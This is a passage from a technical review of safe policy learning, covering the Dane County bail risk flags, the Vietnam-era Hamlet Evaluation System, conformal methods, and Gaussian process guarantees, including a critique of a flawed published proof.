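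However, a tiny difference can change the rule's choice. If D's standard deviation were 1.6, its chance of harm would be 10.6% and the rule would choose B instead. Like the gain-quantile rule, a limit on the chance of harm allows the change with a 1% chance of losing 50. A limit of 0.1 on the average shortfall would rule out that change, whose shortfall is 0.5, but allow both B (0.003) and D (0.06).

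### A risk assessment for judges

The Dane County assessment that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to improve gives each arrestee points for factors such as a violent current charge, a pending charge and earlier convictions. Everyone with at least 4 points, and nobody else, gets a flag for elevated risk of a new violent crime, and the assessment automatically recommends cash bail for them. In a trial, a judge saw the assessment in 948 of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Comparing these with the other cases shows what flagging does to people with 4 or more points and what not flagging does to people with fewer. It gives no direct evidence on what would happen if someone with 5 points had no flag.

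The method fills the gap by assuming that an action's effect changes by at most a set amount from one score to the next. Suppose an option has a known success rate of 70% for people with a score of 4, and the rate can change by at most 5 percentage points for each point of score. The rate for people with a score of 2 must then be between 60% and 80%. If the existing option succeeds 55% of the time for them, switching is an improvement even in the worst case. If it succeeds 65% of the time, switching could do harm, so the method keeps the existing option.

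Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of outcome models that fit both the data and this assumption, $V(\pi, m)$ the average utility of policy $\pi$ under model $m$, and $\pi_0$ the existing policy. The method chooses

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ \big[V(\pi,m) - V(\pi_0)\big].$$

The data come from the existing policy, so that policy's value is the same under every model. The chosen policy can't be worse than the existing one if the true model is in $\mathcal{M}$, as in the method of Xie and colleagues. With limited data, $\mathcal{M}$ is enlarged until it contains the true model with a chosen probability (80% in the main results). This approach is stricter than the constrained rule above because it maximises the worst-case gain instead of the average gain. In an invented example where the right smoothness limit was known, the safe policy raised welfare by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best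 possible policy.

Whether the method changes the threshold for the flag depends on how bad a new violent crime is compared with a flag. If the crime is between 1 and 11 times as bad, the method raises the threshold from 4 points to 6, which removes 95% of the flags. If it is at least 11 times as bad, the threshold stays at 4. Removing a flag avoids one unit of harm, so a switch at 11 means that the method could not rule out an increase in violent crime of 1 in 11, or about 9 percentage points, among the people affected. That is very cautious, given that only 5.8% of all the cases led to a new violent crime.

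The method could not have recommended more flags. The estimated effect of flagging jumped between scores of 5 and 6 points, and each smoothness limit was three times the largest such jump, which gave a limit of 1.3 per point for flagging. Since an effect on a probability must lie between −1 and 1, a limit that large meant the data put almost no restriction on what flagging would do to people with low scores.

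They also tried changing the points instead of the threshold. At 80% confidence, the method gave less weight to earlier violent convictions when a violent crime was counted as only a few times as bad as a flag, and kept the original points when it was counted as at least five times as bad. When they counted the judge's decision to require cash bail as a harm, instead of the flag, they found no safe improvement, since seeing the assessment had little effect on judges or arrestees.

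A theorem covers the error from using a sample. With probability at least $1-\alpha-\delta$, where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level for $\mathcal{M}$, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

$$8C\,\mathcal{R}_n + 14C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest absolute utility of a single case, and $\mathcal{R}_n$ measures how easily the set of candidate policies can fit noise. With 1,891 cases and $\delta = 5\%$, the second term alone is $0.56C$. A loss that large would be a disaster, so the theorem offers little protection in a sample like this one, and the practical protection comes from the cautious choice of $\mathcal{M}$.

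### Limiting harm to groups

The guarantee is also about average outcomes, and Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can meet it while making some groups worse off. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, put the limit on harm to groups instead. Their *Average Conditional Risk* is the share of the population that belongs to groups with a lower expected outcome under the new policy $\delta$ than under the old one:

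$$R(\delta) = P_X\big(E[\text{utility under } \delta \mid X] < E[\text{utility under the old policy} \mid X]\big).$$

A group is everyone with the same recorded characteristics $X$. They illustrate the measure with two policies for a population made up of two equal groups:

| | Gain in first group | Gain in second group | Average gain | Average Conditional Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy I | 4 | −2 | 1 | 50% |
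| Policy II | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both policies would satisfy a limit on the chance of lowering the population average. More data would not reduce the harm to the second group under Policy I, because that harm comes from a real difference between the groups, not from uncertainty.

In practice the gains are uncertain, so Jia and colleagues average $R(\delta)$ over the posterior. They then maximise the posterior mean outcome while keeping this average at or below $\epsilon$. The calculation is fairly simple:

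1. Draw many possible sets of group gains from the posterior.
2. For each group and each possible decision, calculate the average gain over the existing decision, and the share of draws in which that gain is negative.
3. Choose decisions for all the groups that make the total gain as large as possible, while the population-weighted average of those shares stays within $\epsilon$.

The third step applies the limit $\epsilon$ to the average risk across all the groups. In one of their examples, the gain from treatment has mean 10 and standard deviation 10 in one group, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.32 in the other. The old policy treats nobody. Treatment has a 16% chance of harm in the first group and a 0.08% chance in the second. If the groups are equally large, treating everyone has an average risk of 8%, so a 10% limit allows it even though the first group's risk exceeds 10%. With a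 5% limit, the policy treats only the second group, and the average gain falls from 5.5 to 0.5.

A limit on the risk to groups can be less strict than the same limit on the risk to the population. In this example, if the two groups' gains are independent, treating everyone has a 13.6% chance of lowering the population average. A 10% limit on that chance would forbid treating everyone, while a 10% limit on the Average Conditional Risk allows it. Averaging risk over groups protects against harm hidden by a good overall result, but gives less protection against a single very uncertain effect that is large enough to dominate the total.

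The measure also depends on which characteristics the data record. If the data didn't record what separates the two groups in the table, Policy I would have a risk of zero. Harm to individuals within a group is even harder to limit, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome under both policies.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on simulated data sets of 50 to 500 people, with a treatment that helped a quarter of the population and harmed the rest. A tighter limit reduced the true share of people in harmed groups. A limit of around 5% also gave a higher average outcome than no limit, particularly with small or noisy samples. This is consistent with the proof for the posterior-mean rule, which concerns outcomes averaged over the prior. A case where treatment harms three quarters of people favours a method that recommends treatment less readily.

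In other simulations, the data came from a fixed rule, as in Dane County, and the model had to extrapolate. With a prior that assumed a smoother effect, the model extrapolated further and more people ended up in harmed groups. The limit applies to the posterior estimate of harm, so the true harm can be higher.

### A security score from the Vietnam War

Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the American military used to score the security of regions in Vietnam from 1 (least secure) to 5. The system condensed 169 indicators into 20 scores and combined these through three levels of fixed decision tables. Air force commanders used the security scores to help choose targets, and in the last quarter of 1969 they targeted 1,024 of the 1,954 regions. An earlier study had found the strikes largely counterproductive because they increased insurgent activity and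 reduced civic engagement.

Jia and colleagues asked whether different tables, learned from data available at the time, would have improved safety, economic conditions or civic life in January 1970. They kept the structure of the system and required that a better input never lower the final score. They first relearned only the last table, which combines the military, political and socioeconomic scores, and then relearned all the tables together.

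With $\epsilon = 10\%$, the new last table gave regions higher security ratings overall, which would probably have led to fewer strikes. It put less weight on the military score and more on the socioeconomic one when the aim was regional safety or a better economy. Relearning all the tables also raised the weight on socioeconomic conditions for all three outcomes. Looser limits changed more of the last table and raised the expected outcome, as they must when the same posterior is used to choose and evaluate the policy.

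Nobody can check these improvements against what would have happened under different security scores. Regions with the same 20 scores always received the same security score, so the predictions for any other score depend on the prior, though Jia and colleagues varied its smoothness and found broadly similar results. The method also assumes that one region's score doesn't affect outcomes in another, which is doubtful when fighters can move away from a region under attack. The direction of the result agrees with the earlier study of the strikes, so it is more believable than the size.

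### Error margins from held-out data

Both of these methods, like guarantees for Gaussian process models, need an assumption about how outcomes behave where there are no data. *Conformal calibration* instead sets an error margin by checking predictions against data that the model has not seen. Suppose a model predicts how patients do under standard care, and researchers compare its predictions with the outcomes of 99 patients they left out when fitting it. If the next patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the next outcome has only a 1% chance of exceeding its prediction by more than the largest of the 99 errors. This holds for any distribution of outcomes and any model, although a poor model produces wide margins.

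The essential assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. This fails if, for example, the new patients are older, but researchers can restore it by giving more weight to older patients in the held-out data, if the weights are correct.

Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, use such margins when testing treatments one after another. A new treatment should not leave a patient more than $\omega$ worse off than standard care would have, but nobody observes what standard care would have done for that patient. They replace the missing outcome with a conformal upper bound $\hat U$, which it exceeds with probability at most $\epsilon$, and count a treatment with outcome $Y$ as safe if

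$$Y - \hat U + \omega \ge 0.$$

A second mechanism tracks how often treatments fail this test and becomes more cautious when failures are too frequent. Some violations go undetected, so the method has to aim for a lower rate of detected failures, $(\alpha - \epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, to keep the overall rate of violations at or below $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, this target is 9.1%. Each further estimated quantity lowers the target. With an $\alpha$ of 5% and four such quantities at 1% each, it is only about 1%.

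Under their theorem, each step is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided the weights are correct. But for the second mechanism, the proof uses an earlier result that only limits the share of failures over a whole run, so the guarantee is more convincing for the run than for any one patient.

"Worse off" here also refers to a patient's actual outcome, including luck, not the expected outcome. This makes the test so demanding that a treatment that is modestly better for everyone would fail it. If luck under the two treatments is independent and normal with standard deviation 1, a new treatment needs an average advantage of $1.81 - \omega$ to keep the chance of a loss larger than $\omega$ at 10%.

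Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, where the missing outcomes can be calculated, and on film recommendations. They set $\alpha$ to 10% and $\epsilon$ to 1%, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Detected failures stayed below 10%, and only a few of them were true violations. Optimisation without a safety limit produced failure rates far above 10%. Raising the tolerance $\omega$ reduced returns to standard care and improved results on the main objective.

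In further simulations, noisy data or a poor prediction model made the method return to standard care more often but didn't make it exceed the limit on harm. It did exceed the limit when the held-out data came from a different range of cases than the new ones and the weights didn't correct for this, because the error margins no longer held.

### Blending a safe policy with an ambitious one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy $\pi_0$ and a policy $\pi_1$ that someone has optimised for reward but not tested. Both choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method blends them by capping how much more likely an action can become:

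$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a) \propto \min\{\pi_1(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\}.$$

Suppose the safe policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the optimised policy with 0.2 and 0.8. The first action never breaks the safety constraint, and the second breaks it 30% of the time. The violation rate is therefore 3% for the safe policy and 24% for the optimised one. At $\beta = 4$, the capped values are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to probabilities of one third and two thirds. The violation rate is then 20%, so 4 is the largest $\beta$ that meets a 20% limit.

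In reality nobody knows the violation rates, so the method estimates them from the safe policy's record:

1. Start with a $\beta$ so small that the blend is just the safe policy.
2. Weight each past case by how much more or less likely the blend is to take the action in question.
3. Add one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, and calculate the weighted average loss.
4. Raise $\beta$ in small steps, and stop at the last value before the estimate exceeds the limit $\alpha$.

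The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon_s,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon_s$ is a bound on the average proportional change in $\beta$ when one past case is replaced by another. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon_s = 0.05$, the bound is 0.24. The loss can therefore exceed the stated limit somewhat, particularly if a few cases largely determine $\beta$.

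The guarantee requires that the safe policy meets the limit and that the kinds of situation it faces don't change. It holds only on average over situations and data sets, so it may fail for a particular kind of patient. After the first round the exact weights are too hard to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. The method takes the largest $\beta$ that looks safe without checking whether this increases the reward, so it relies on the optimised policy being better.

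Their experiments measured how often the chosen actions broke a constraint:

- In a search for high-scoring sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for designing molecules, more than 80% of the proposals became invalid without the method. It kept the rate under control, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.
- In choosing which data to collect for three prediction tasks, it kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit.
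- In a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a 40% target, it stayed well below the target at all three settings tried. A standard constrained method exceeded the target, and its reward was no better or slightly worse.

These results are encouraging, although a limit of 60% is hardly cautious, and an invalid sequence costs much less than a harmed patient.

The method could not have helped in Dane County or Vietnam, where each existing rule always produced the same decision from the same facts. If the safe policy never takes an action in some situation, $\beta\,\pi_0(a)$ is zero for every $\beta$, so the blend never takes that action either. The blend would therefore have reproduced the existing rules.

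## Does the guarantee of improvement hold when the prior is wrong?

The gain-quantile rule has an exact guarantee if the true outcome function is a draw from the prior and the noise follows the model. Let $i^*$ be the change that the rule proposes. The $\alpha$ quantile of its gain is above zero, so

$$P(g_{i^*} > 0 \mid D) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

As with posterior means, searching through thousands of candidates doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the data alone determine which change the rule proposes. If a decision maker applied the rule at the 5% level to many problems drawn from the prior, at least 95% of the approved changes would help.

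### One fixed truth

The guarantee holds on average over the prior, but it can fail badly for particular true gains. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with the same prior standard deviation (5) and standard error (3.75) as Change A. A candidate passes at 5% if its estimate is above 7.7. If all 1,000 true gains are −1, each candidate has only a 1% chance of passing, but about ten will pass, so the rule almost certainly proposes a harmful change.

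A guarantee that covers every possible truth needs *uniform* margins, which hold for all the candidates at once, rather than *pointwise* margins, which each hold for one candidate at a time. The lower-confidence-bound rule has uniform margins, and with 1,000 candidates it requires an estimate above $3.88 \times 3.75 = 14.6$.

Someone who trusts the prior can reply that 1,000 gains of exactly −1 are practically impossible if gains have a standard deviation of 5. The mistake would also be visible in the data, since the estimates would have a standard deviation of 3.75 instead of 6.25. A hierarchical model would correct for this and reject every candidate. That check is much weaker when a single unknown function describes all the candidates, because the data then come from only one draw from the prior.

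Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, point out the same limit in their own method. The method controls a simulated chemical reactor by choosing the action with the highest $\mu - 3\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation for the expected return. For one fixed action, the expected return exceeds this bound with a posterior probability of 99.87%. But the search compares several hundred actions at each step, and the 99.87% doesn't apply to all their bounds at once. If the errors for 300 actions were independent, the probability that every bound holds would be only 67%.

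If the posterior were exactly right, the 99.87% would still apply to the action chosen from a given state. On held-out runs, 94% of the returns fell inside the model's 95% intervals, which suggests that the intervals are well calibrated for actions like the recorded ones. Nobody can check this for actions far from the data. There, $\sigma$ depends on the kernel, and a search for the highest score can find the places where the kernel is wrong.

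### What more data can guarantee

Mueller and colleagues prove several results that don't require the truth to be a draw from the prior. Their Theorem 1 concerns one individual and one change. Let $Q_\alpha$ be the quantile that the rule calculates and $g$ the true gain. On average over data sets of size $n$ with $d$ features,

$$E\,|Q_\alpha - g| \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\Big(L+\frac{1}{a}\Big)\,\Psi(n)^{1/[2(d+1)]}.$$

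Here $\Psi(n)$ bounds the model's squared error averaged over the feature space, $L$ is the function's steepest possible slope, $a$ is the lowest data density in the space, and $C$ is a constant. If the right-hand side goes to zero, the quantile converges to the true gain, and the caution disappears because no uncertainty about the gain remains.

The exponent is small because a model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong at a single point, including the proposed change. If slopes are at most 1, an error of 0.1 at one point must extend to nearby points, but it can fall to zero within a distance of about 0.1. With ten features, a ball of that radius fills less than a billionth of the space, so the error barely raises the average.

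The resulting rates are very slow. One popular choice is the Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, which allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. With this kernel and a truth at least that smooth, halving the bound takes about 28 times as much data with one feature, about 340 times as much with two, and about 260,000 times as much with four. From nine features on, the printed bound *grows* with the amount of data, so it provides no guarantee. The yeast application has ten features and the news application has 29.

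Those applications use the squared-exponential kernel, for which the typical rate is a power of $1/\ln n$. Even that rate requires the truth to have more than $d/2$ derivatives, which means more than five for the yeast data and more than 14 for the articles. (These are upper bounds. The real error may well shrink much faster.)

The theorem also assumes that every function the prior allows has slopes no steeper than $L$. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel violates this assumption, because the slope at any point is normally distributed and so has some probability of exceeding $L$, however large $L$ is. Restricting the prior to functions with limited slopes would solve this, but the posterior would no longer be normal and the simple quantile formula would no longer be exact.

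Theorem 2 extends the result to the average gain over a population. It keeps the slow term from Theorem 1 and adds a term proportional to $L\sqrt{d/n}$, because the individuals in the data are only a sample of the population. It also requires the change to keep everyone inside the feature space. Another assumption puts some individuals arbitrarily close to every edge, so adding the same nonzero amount to a covariate for everyone would push some of them out. As stated, the theorem therefore covers changes that set a covariate to the same value for everyone, but not changes that shift it by the same nonzero amount.

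### Checking the theorem for a fixed truth

Mueller and colleagues' Theorem 6 is closer to what a decision maker wants, because it applies to any amount of data. It assumes that the truth $f^*$ is a fixed function with a finite *norm* under the kernel. The norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is. If the prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere, a function with norm 1 never goes above 1 or below −1. The theorem states that the quantile is below the true gain with probability greater than

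$$1 - C(n+1)\exp\left(-\frac{z_\alpha^2 - 2\|f^*\|^2}{\gamma_n}\right).$$

The *information gain* $\gamma_n$ measures how much we could learn about the function from $n$ observations in the most informative places. One observation whose noise is as large as the prior uncertainty contributes 0.35.

The proof builds on a result of Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predicted outcome is within $\sqrt\beta$ posterior standard deviations of the truth, where

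$$\beta = 2\|f^*\|^2 + 300\,\gamma_n\,[\ln((n+1)/\delta)]^3.$$

The first step in the proof of Theorem 6 sets $-z_\alpha$ equal to $\sqrt\beta$ and solves for $\delta$. Since the logarithm is cubed, the solution is

$$\delta = (n+1)\exp\left(-\left[\frac{z_\alpha^2 - 2\|f^*\|^2}{300\,\gamma_n}\right]^{1/3}\right).$$

The printed proof leaves out the cube root. The theorem statement also drops the 300, apparently absorbing it into the constant $C$, but $C$ multiplies the exponential and can't absorb a factor inside it.

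These slips greatly reduce the required margin. With a norm of 1, an information gain of 5, 161 observations (as in the yeast data) and a 5% chance of error, the correct formula requires a margin of about 890 posterior standard deviations. Omitting the cube reduces this to 110, and also omitting the 300 (with $C=1$) reduces it to 6.5. The rule at $\alpha = 0.05$ uses only 1.645. At that value, even the printed theorem gives no useful guarantee, because its lower bound on the probability is −140.

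The last step of the proof has a different problem. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the posterior standard deviations of the outcome before and after the change, $s_g$ that of the gain, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the amounts by which the true outcomes exceed their posterior means. Then

$$\text{true gain} - Q_\alpha = e_1 - e_0 + \sqrt\beta\, s_g,$$

and the proof has to show that this is at least zero. It replaces $s_g$ with $s_0+s_1$, which is at least as large, and shows that the new expression is at least zero. That tells us nothing about the original, smaller expression.

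In the earlier example where both standard deviations were 1 and the correlation was 0.9, $s_g$ was 0.447. The bounds on the separate outcomes allow $e_1 - e_0$ to be as low as $-2\sqrt\beta$, while the last term adds back only $0.447\sqrt\beta$. The proof does establish a guarantee for a stricter rule that subtracts $\sqrt\beta\,(s_0+s_1)$ from the mean gain. This rule is the same demanding test with separate intervals discussed earlier, and it would reject nearly all small edits.

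The theorem can be repaired by bounding the gain directly. Let $k_n$ be the posterior covariance function and $\mu$ the posterior mean. In the function space that belongs to $k_n$, the error in the gain is an inner product, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$|e_1 - e_0| = \big|\langle f^*-\mu,\; k_n(T(x),\cdot) - k_n(x,\cdot)\rangle\big| \le \|f^*-\mu\|_n\; s_g.$$

The last factor is $s_g$ because the squared norm of $k_n(T(x),\cdot) - k_n(x,\cdot)$ equals the variance of the gain, which is $s_1^2 + s_0^2$ minus twice the covariance. The other factor measures the size of the whole error function. By an identity in *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026), its square is the ordinary squared norm of the error plus the sum, over the data points, of the squared error divided by the noise variance. Srinivas and colleagues show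 that this factor is at most $\sqrt\beta$ as part of proving their own result. The guarantee therefore holds for every individual and every change simultaneously, and the margin still accounts for the covariance. The remaining problem is the size of the margin.

### Smaller margins

Nobody would use a margin of 890. Srinivas and colleagues did not optimise their constants, and in experiments with functions drawn from the prior they got better results after dividing even a much smaller $\beta$ by five. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, give the current standard margin. With the information gain defined as above and the noise level set correctly, it is

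$$\|f^*\| + \sqrt{2\gamma_n + 2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

which is 5.0 in the same example. Applied to the gain, this means running the rule with an $\alpha$ of about 0.0000003.

This margin allows for adaptively collected data, where someone chooses each input after seeing the earlier outcomes. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that the $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ growth is then unavoidable for at least one kernel, though the question is still open for the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels. But the features of yeast samples and news articles do not depend on the noise in earlier outcomes. For data like these, *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) notes that a tighter margin is valid.

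A result in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) lets us bound how much the model is likely to overestimate a gain. The paper shows that the posterior variance is the sum of the largest squared error the model could make without noise if the truth had norm 1 and the variance that noise adds to the prediction. The same holds for a gain, because it is a difference between two outcomes. For the gain, let $b$ be the worst noiseless error and $v$ the standard deviation due to noise, so that $b^2 + v^2 = s_g^2$, the posterior variance of the gain. If the noise is normal and the truth has norm $B$, the model overestimates the gain by more than $Bb + 1.645v$ at most 5% of the time. By Cauchy-Schwarz, this threshold is at most $s_g\sqrt{B^2+1.645^2}$.

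For a norm of 1 and a single change picked in advance, the margin is 1.93. With 1,000 candidates, each can have an error probability of at most 0.005%, which raises the margin to $\sqrt{1+3.89^2} = 4.0$.

| What the 95% guarantee covers | Margin, in posterior standard deviations | Mean gain needed if the standard deviation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed change, if the truth is a draw from the prior | 1.645 | 0.49 |
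| One change picked in advance, for a fixed truth of norm 1 | 1.93 | 0.58 |
| The best of 1,000 changes, for a fixed truth of norm 1 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Every change, with adaptively collected data | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| The same, with the bound from 2009 | 890 | 267 |

Change B, with a mean gain of 0.6, would pass in the top two rows and fail in the others. So for a single change, the usual rule is close to a guarantee that needs no prior. If the truth has norm 1, the rule at $\alpha = 0.05$ approves a harmful change picked in advance at most 9.6% of the time. Most of the extra margin is needed because the change is found by searching rather than picked in advance.

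All of this depends on the norm, which is unknown. At a norm of 3, the margin for one change is 3.4 instead of 1.93, and the usual rule has no guarantee of this kind when the norm is above 1.645. The norm-based and Bayesian guarantees also cover different functions, and neither is a special case of the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn from the prior almost surely has an infinite norm under the same kernel, because it is too rough.

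Two other approaches help in special cases. If the noise has a known limit, *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds that hold with certainty rather than only with high probability. For particular kernels, *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) derives uniform bounds. It uses the similarity of errors at neighbouring inputs to keep the margin finite even when the set of candidates is infinite.

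### When the kernel is wrong

Every margin so far assumes that the kernel and the noise level are correct. Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, give an example where the kernel is wrong. They drew a function from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1, then fitted a model with a length scale of 3. After three observations, the model's 95% band was narrow and mostly missed the true function, and further observations did not correct it.

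An example with a single noiseless observation shows why. One unit away from the observation, the model's posterior standard deviation is 0.32, because the model treats the function as nearly flat over that distance. The actual error has a standard deviation of 1.06, so the 95% band contains the true value only about 45% of the time.

Mueller and colleagues choose the length scales that make the observed data most probable, and then treat them as known. That would probably catch an error as large as this one, given enough data. Neiswanger and Ramdas expect such tuning to help only if the kernel is a good match and the function is about equally smooth everywhere. Smoothness is also easy to get wrong. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) finds that when it is wrong, intervals contain the true value much less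 often than they should. The paper proposes comparing the model's variance with one from cross-validation and widening the intervals where the two disagree, though this makes them wider than necessary if the model was right.

In a model with a small, fixed number of parameters, enough data will largely correct a bad prior, and a 95% Bayesian interval ends up containing the truth in about 95% of data sets. Neiswanger and Ramdas quote a lecture by the statistician David Freedman, who warned that this fails for even the simplest models with infinitely many parameters, such as an unknown function. In those models, how often the interval contains the truth depends on the details of the prior.

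As with a hidden common cause, more data can make matters worse if the model can't represent the truth. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) fits a straight line to data from a sine wave, using 15, 50 and then 250 observations. The posterior becomes increasingly concentrated around the wrong line. A missing variable can have a similar effect. In simulations for *Position* (2025), ordinary 90% Bayesian intervals covered fewer than 90% of outcomes when the model lacked one relevant variable. Recalibrating the intervals solved the problem when that variable had a coefficient of 1 but not when it had a coefficient of 3, partly for numerical reasons.

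### Bands that tolerate a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas propose a *confidence sequence*, a band that remains valid under any prior as long as the noise model is right. For each possible function $f$, they calculate

$$R(f) = \frac{\text{average probability of the data over functions drawn from the prior}}{\text{probability of the data if } f \text{ is the truth}}.$$

They discard a function once this ratio reaches 20, meaning the prior's functions explain the data 20 times better on average than it does. The ratio is 1 before any data arrive. For the true function, each new observation leaves the ratio unchanged on average, however bad the prior is. Because the ratio is also non-negative, Ville's inequality implies that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So with at least 95% probability, the true function is never discarded and the band always contains its value at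 every candidate.

Change B illustrates the drawback. Its estimate is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.30. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the set of gains with a ratio below 20 runs from −0.42 to 1.62, which includes zero, so B no longer passes. To pass, its estimate would have to be about 3.4 standard errors above zero instead of 2. A badly wrong prior would widen the interval further, but the interval would still be valid.

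When the unknown is a whole function, the band is useless without some limit on how wiggly the function can be, because an arbitrarily wiggly function could take any value between two data points. Neiswanger and Ramdas impose a mild limit through a parameter that moves the method slightly towards the usual posterior. This is sensible, but their experiments therefore don't use the exact setting for which the guarantee holds whatever the prior. The band also began to fail when the noise was larger than the model assumed. Raising the ratio to the power of 0.75, which weakens the evidence against each function, gave promising results in that case.

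A decision maker who keeps receiving outcomes can correct the model's uncertainty interval without trusting the model much. Kim, Zecchin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction*, adjust a Gaussian process's interval after every observation. In the simplest version, with a 10% target miss rate, each outcome outside the interval (a miss) widens it by nine steps and each outcome inside narrows it by one, so the width settles where about one outcome in ten is a miss. Their own method lets the adjustment differ between regions of the input space, but its limit on misses is slightly looser.

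The limit on the miss rate applies directly to noisy outcomes. For the true function, the limit can be twice as high, or higher if the noise is asymmetric, so a 10% target can allow a miss rate of 20% or more. The limit is also a long-run average. Someone with fixed data and one decision to make can't use this correction, because they never see the outcome that would reveal a miss.

### Side effects on other variables

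A change can also do harm even when the model has learned the outcome function perfectly. Suppose an article's popularity equals twice its positivity minus three times its length. The model predicts that raising positivity by one unit will raise popularity by 2. If the editor does this by adding adjectives, as in the earlier example, and the article becomes one unit longer, popularity actually falls by 1. Because the function is known exactly, this change passes at any $\alpha$.

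Mueller and colleagues' Theorem 3 concerns changes that fix some covariates at constants. Side effects don't matter if every direct cause of the outcome is either fixed or unaffected by the fixed covariates, because the average outcome is then the same as if the other covariates had not changed. In the example, this condition fails because length is a direct cause that responds to positivity. It would hold if the editor also fixed the length.

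Theorem 4 shows that if no direct cause of the outcome affects another, the best change to at most $k$ covariates (using as few as possible) is safe from side effects. Such a change fixes only direct causes, because fixing anything else adds nothing to the predicted gain, and by assumption fixing one direct cause doesn't change the others. Both theorems assume the outcome function is known, so with real data they also need the model to have converged.

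The safe change isn't necessarily the best one available. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two covariates, and raising a third covariate by one unit raises both of them by one unit. Raising only the third by one unit would then increase the outcome by 2. But a rule that may change only one covariate will raise one of the first two instead, for a gain of 1, because the outcome doesn't depend on the third once the other two are given.

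An alternative is to learn the causal structure before choosing a change. Mueller and colleagues compared their method with LiNGAM, which infers a network of linear causal effects from data with non-Gaussian noise. They took two such networks from the paper that introduced LiNGAM and drew 100 data sets from each. Each method proposed shifting one variable by at most one standard deviation, and Mueller and colleagues calculated the shift's true effect, including its side effects. The two methods performed equally well on average and at the 5% quantile, except in rare cases with very small samples.

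This is a good result for a model that left out side effects and had the wrong noise assumption, on data that suited LiNGAM perfectly. The test is fairly easy, though, because the best shift in a linear network is always as large as the limit allows, so a method only has to pick the right variable and direction. It could badly misestimate the size of the gain and still match LiNGAM.

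## Does caution help or hurt given what the data cover?

Caution changes the choice between options only when the data cover them unevenly, since an equal penalty for uncertainty leaves their order unchanged. With uneven coverage, the penalty favours options with a lot of data, which helps if those options are good and hurts if the best option has little data.

### Three rules and three options

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a whole family of rules at once. Option $i$ has $n_i$ recorded outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, and $\hat v_i$ is their average. The rule chooses the option with the highest

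$$\hat v_i + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $c$ gives the lower-confidence-bound rule. At $c = 0$ the rule picks the highest raw average. Xiao and colleagues call this rule "greedy". Petrik and colleagues use the same name for the posterior-mean rule, but the $c = 0$ rule uses no prior. A positive $c$ gives an optimistic rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty even though no further experiments will follow.

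Suppose three options have 100, 4 and 1 recorded outcomes. One option is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The table shows how often each rule picks the option worth 1, using a margin of two standard errors.

| Data on the best option | Cautious ($c=-2$) | Raw average ($c=0$) | Optimistic ($c=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outcomes | 99.7% | 82% | 14% |
| 4 outcomes | 64% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 outcome | 21% | 78% | 96% |

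Each rule does best in one row. If the three cases are equally likely, the average success rates are 62% for the cautious rule, 80% for the raw average and 53% for the optimistic rule.

The posterior-mean rule does better than all three if the decision maker knows that one option is worth 1 and the others 0, and thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. It then picks the option with the highest $n_i(\hat v_i - 1/2)$ and succeeds 91% of the time. A hundred outcomes are enough to show whether the first option is the good one, so this rule rejects that option when it is bad. The raw-average rule sometimes picks it anyway, when the noisy averages of the other two both fall below zero.

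### Why the worst case doesn't separate them

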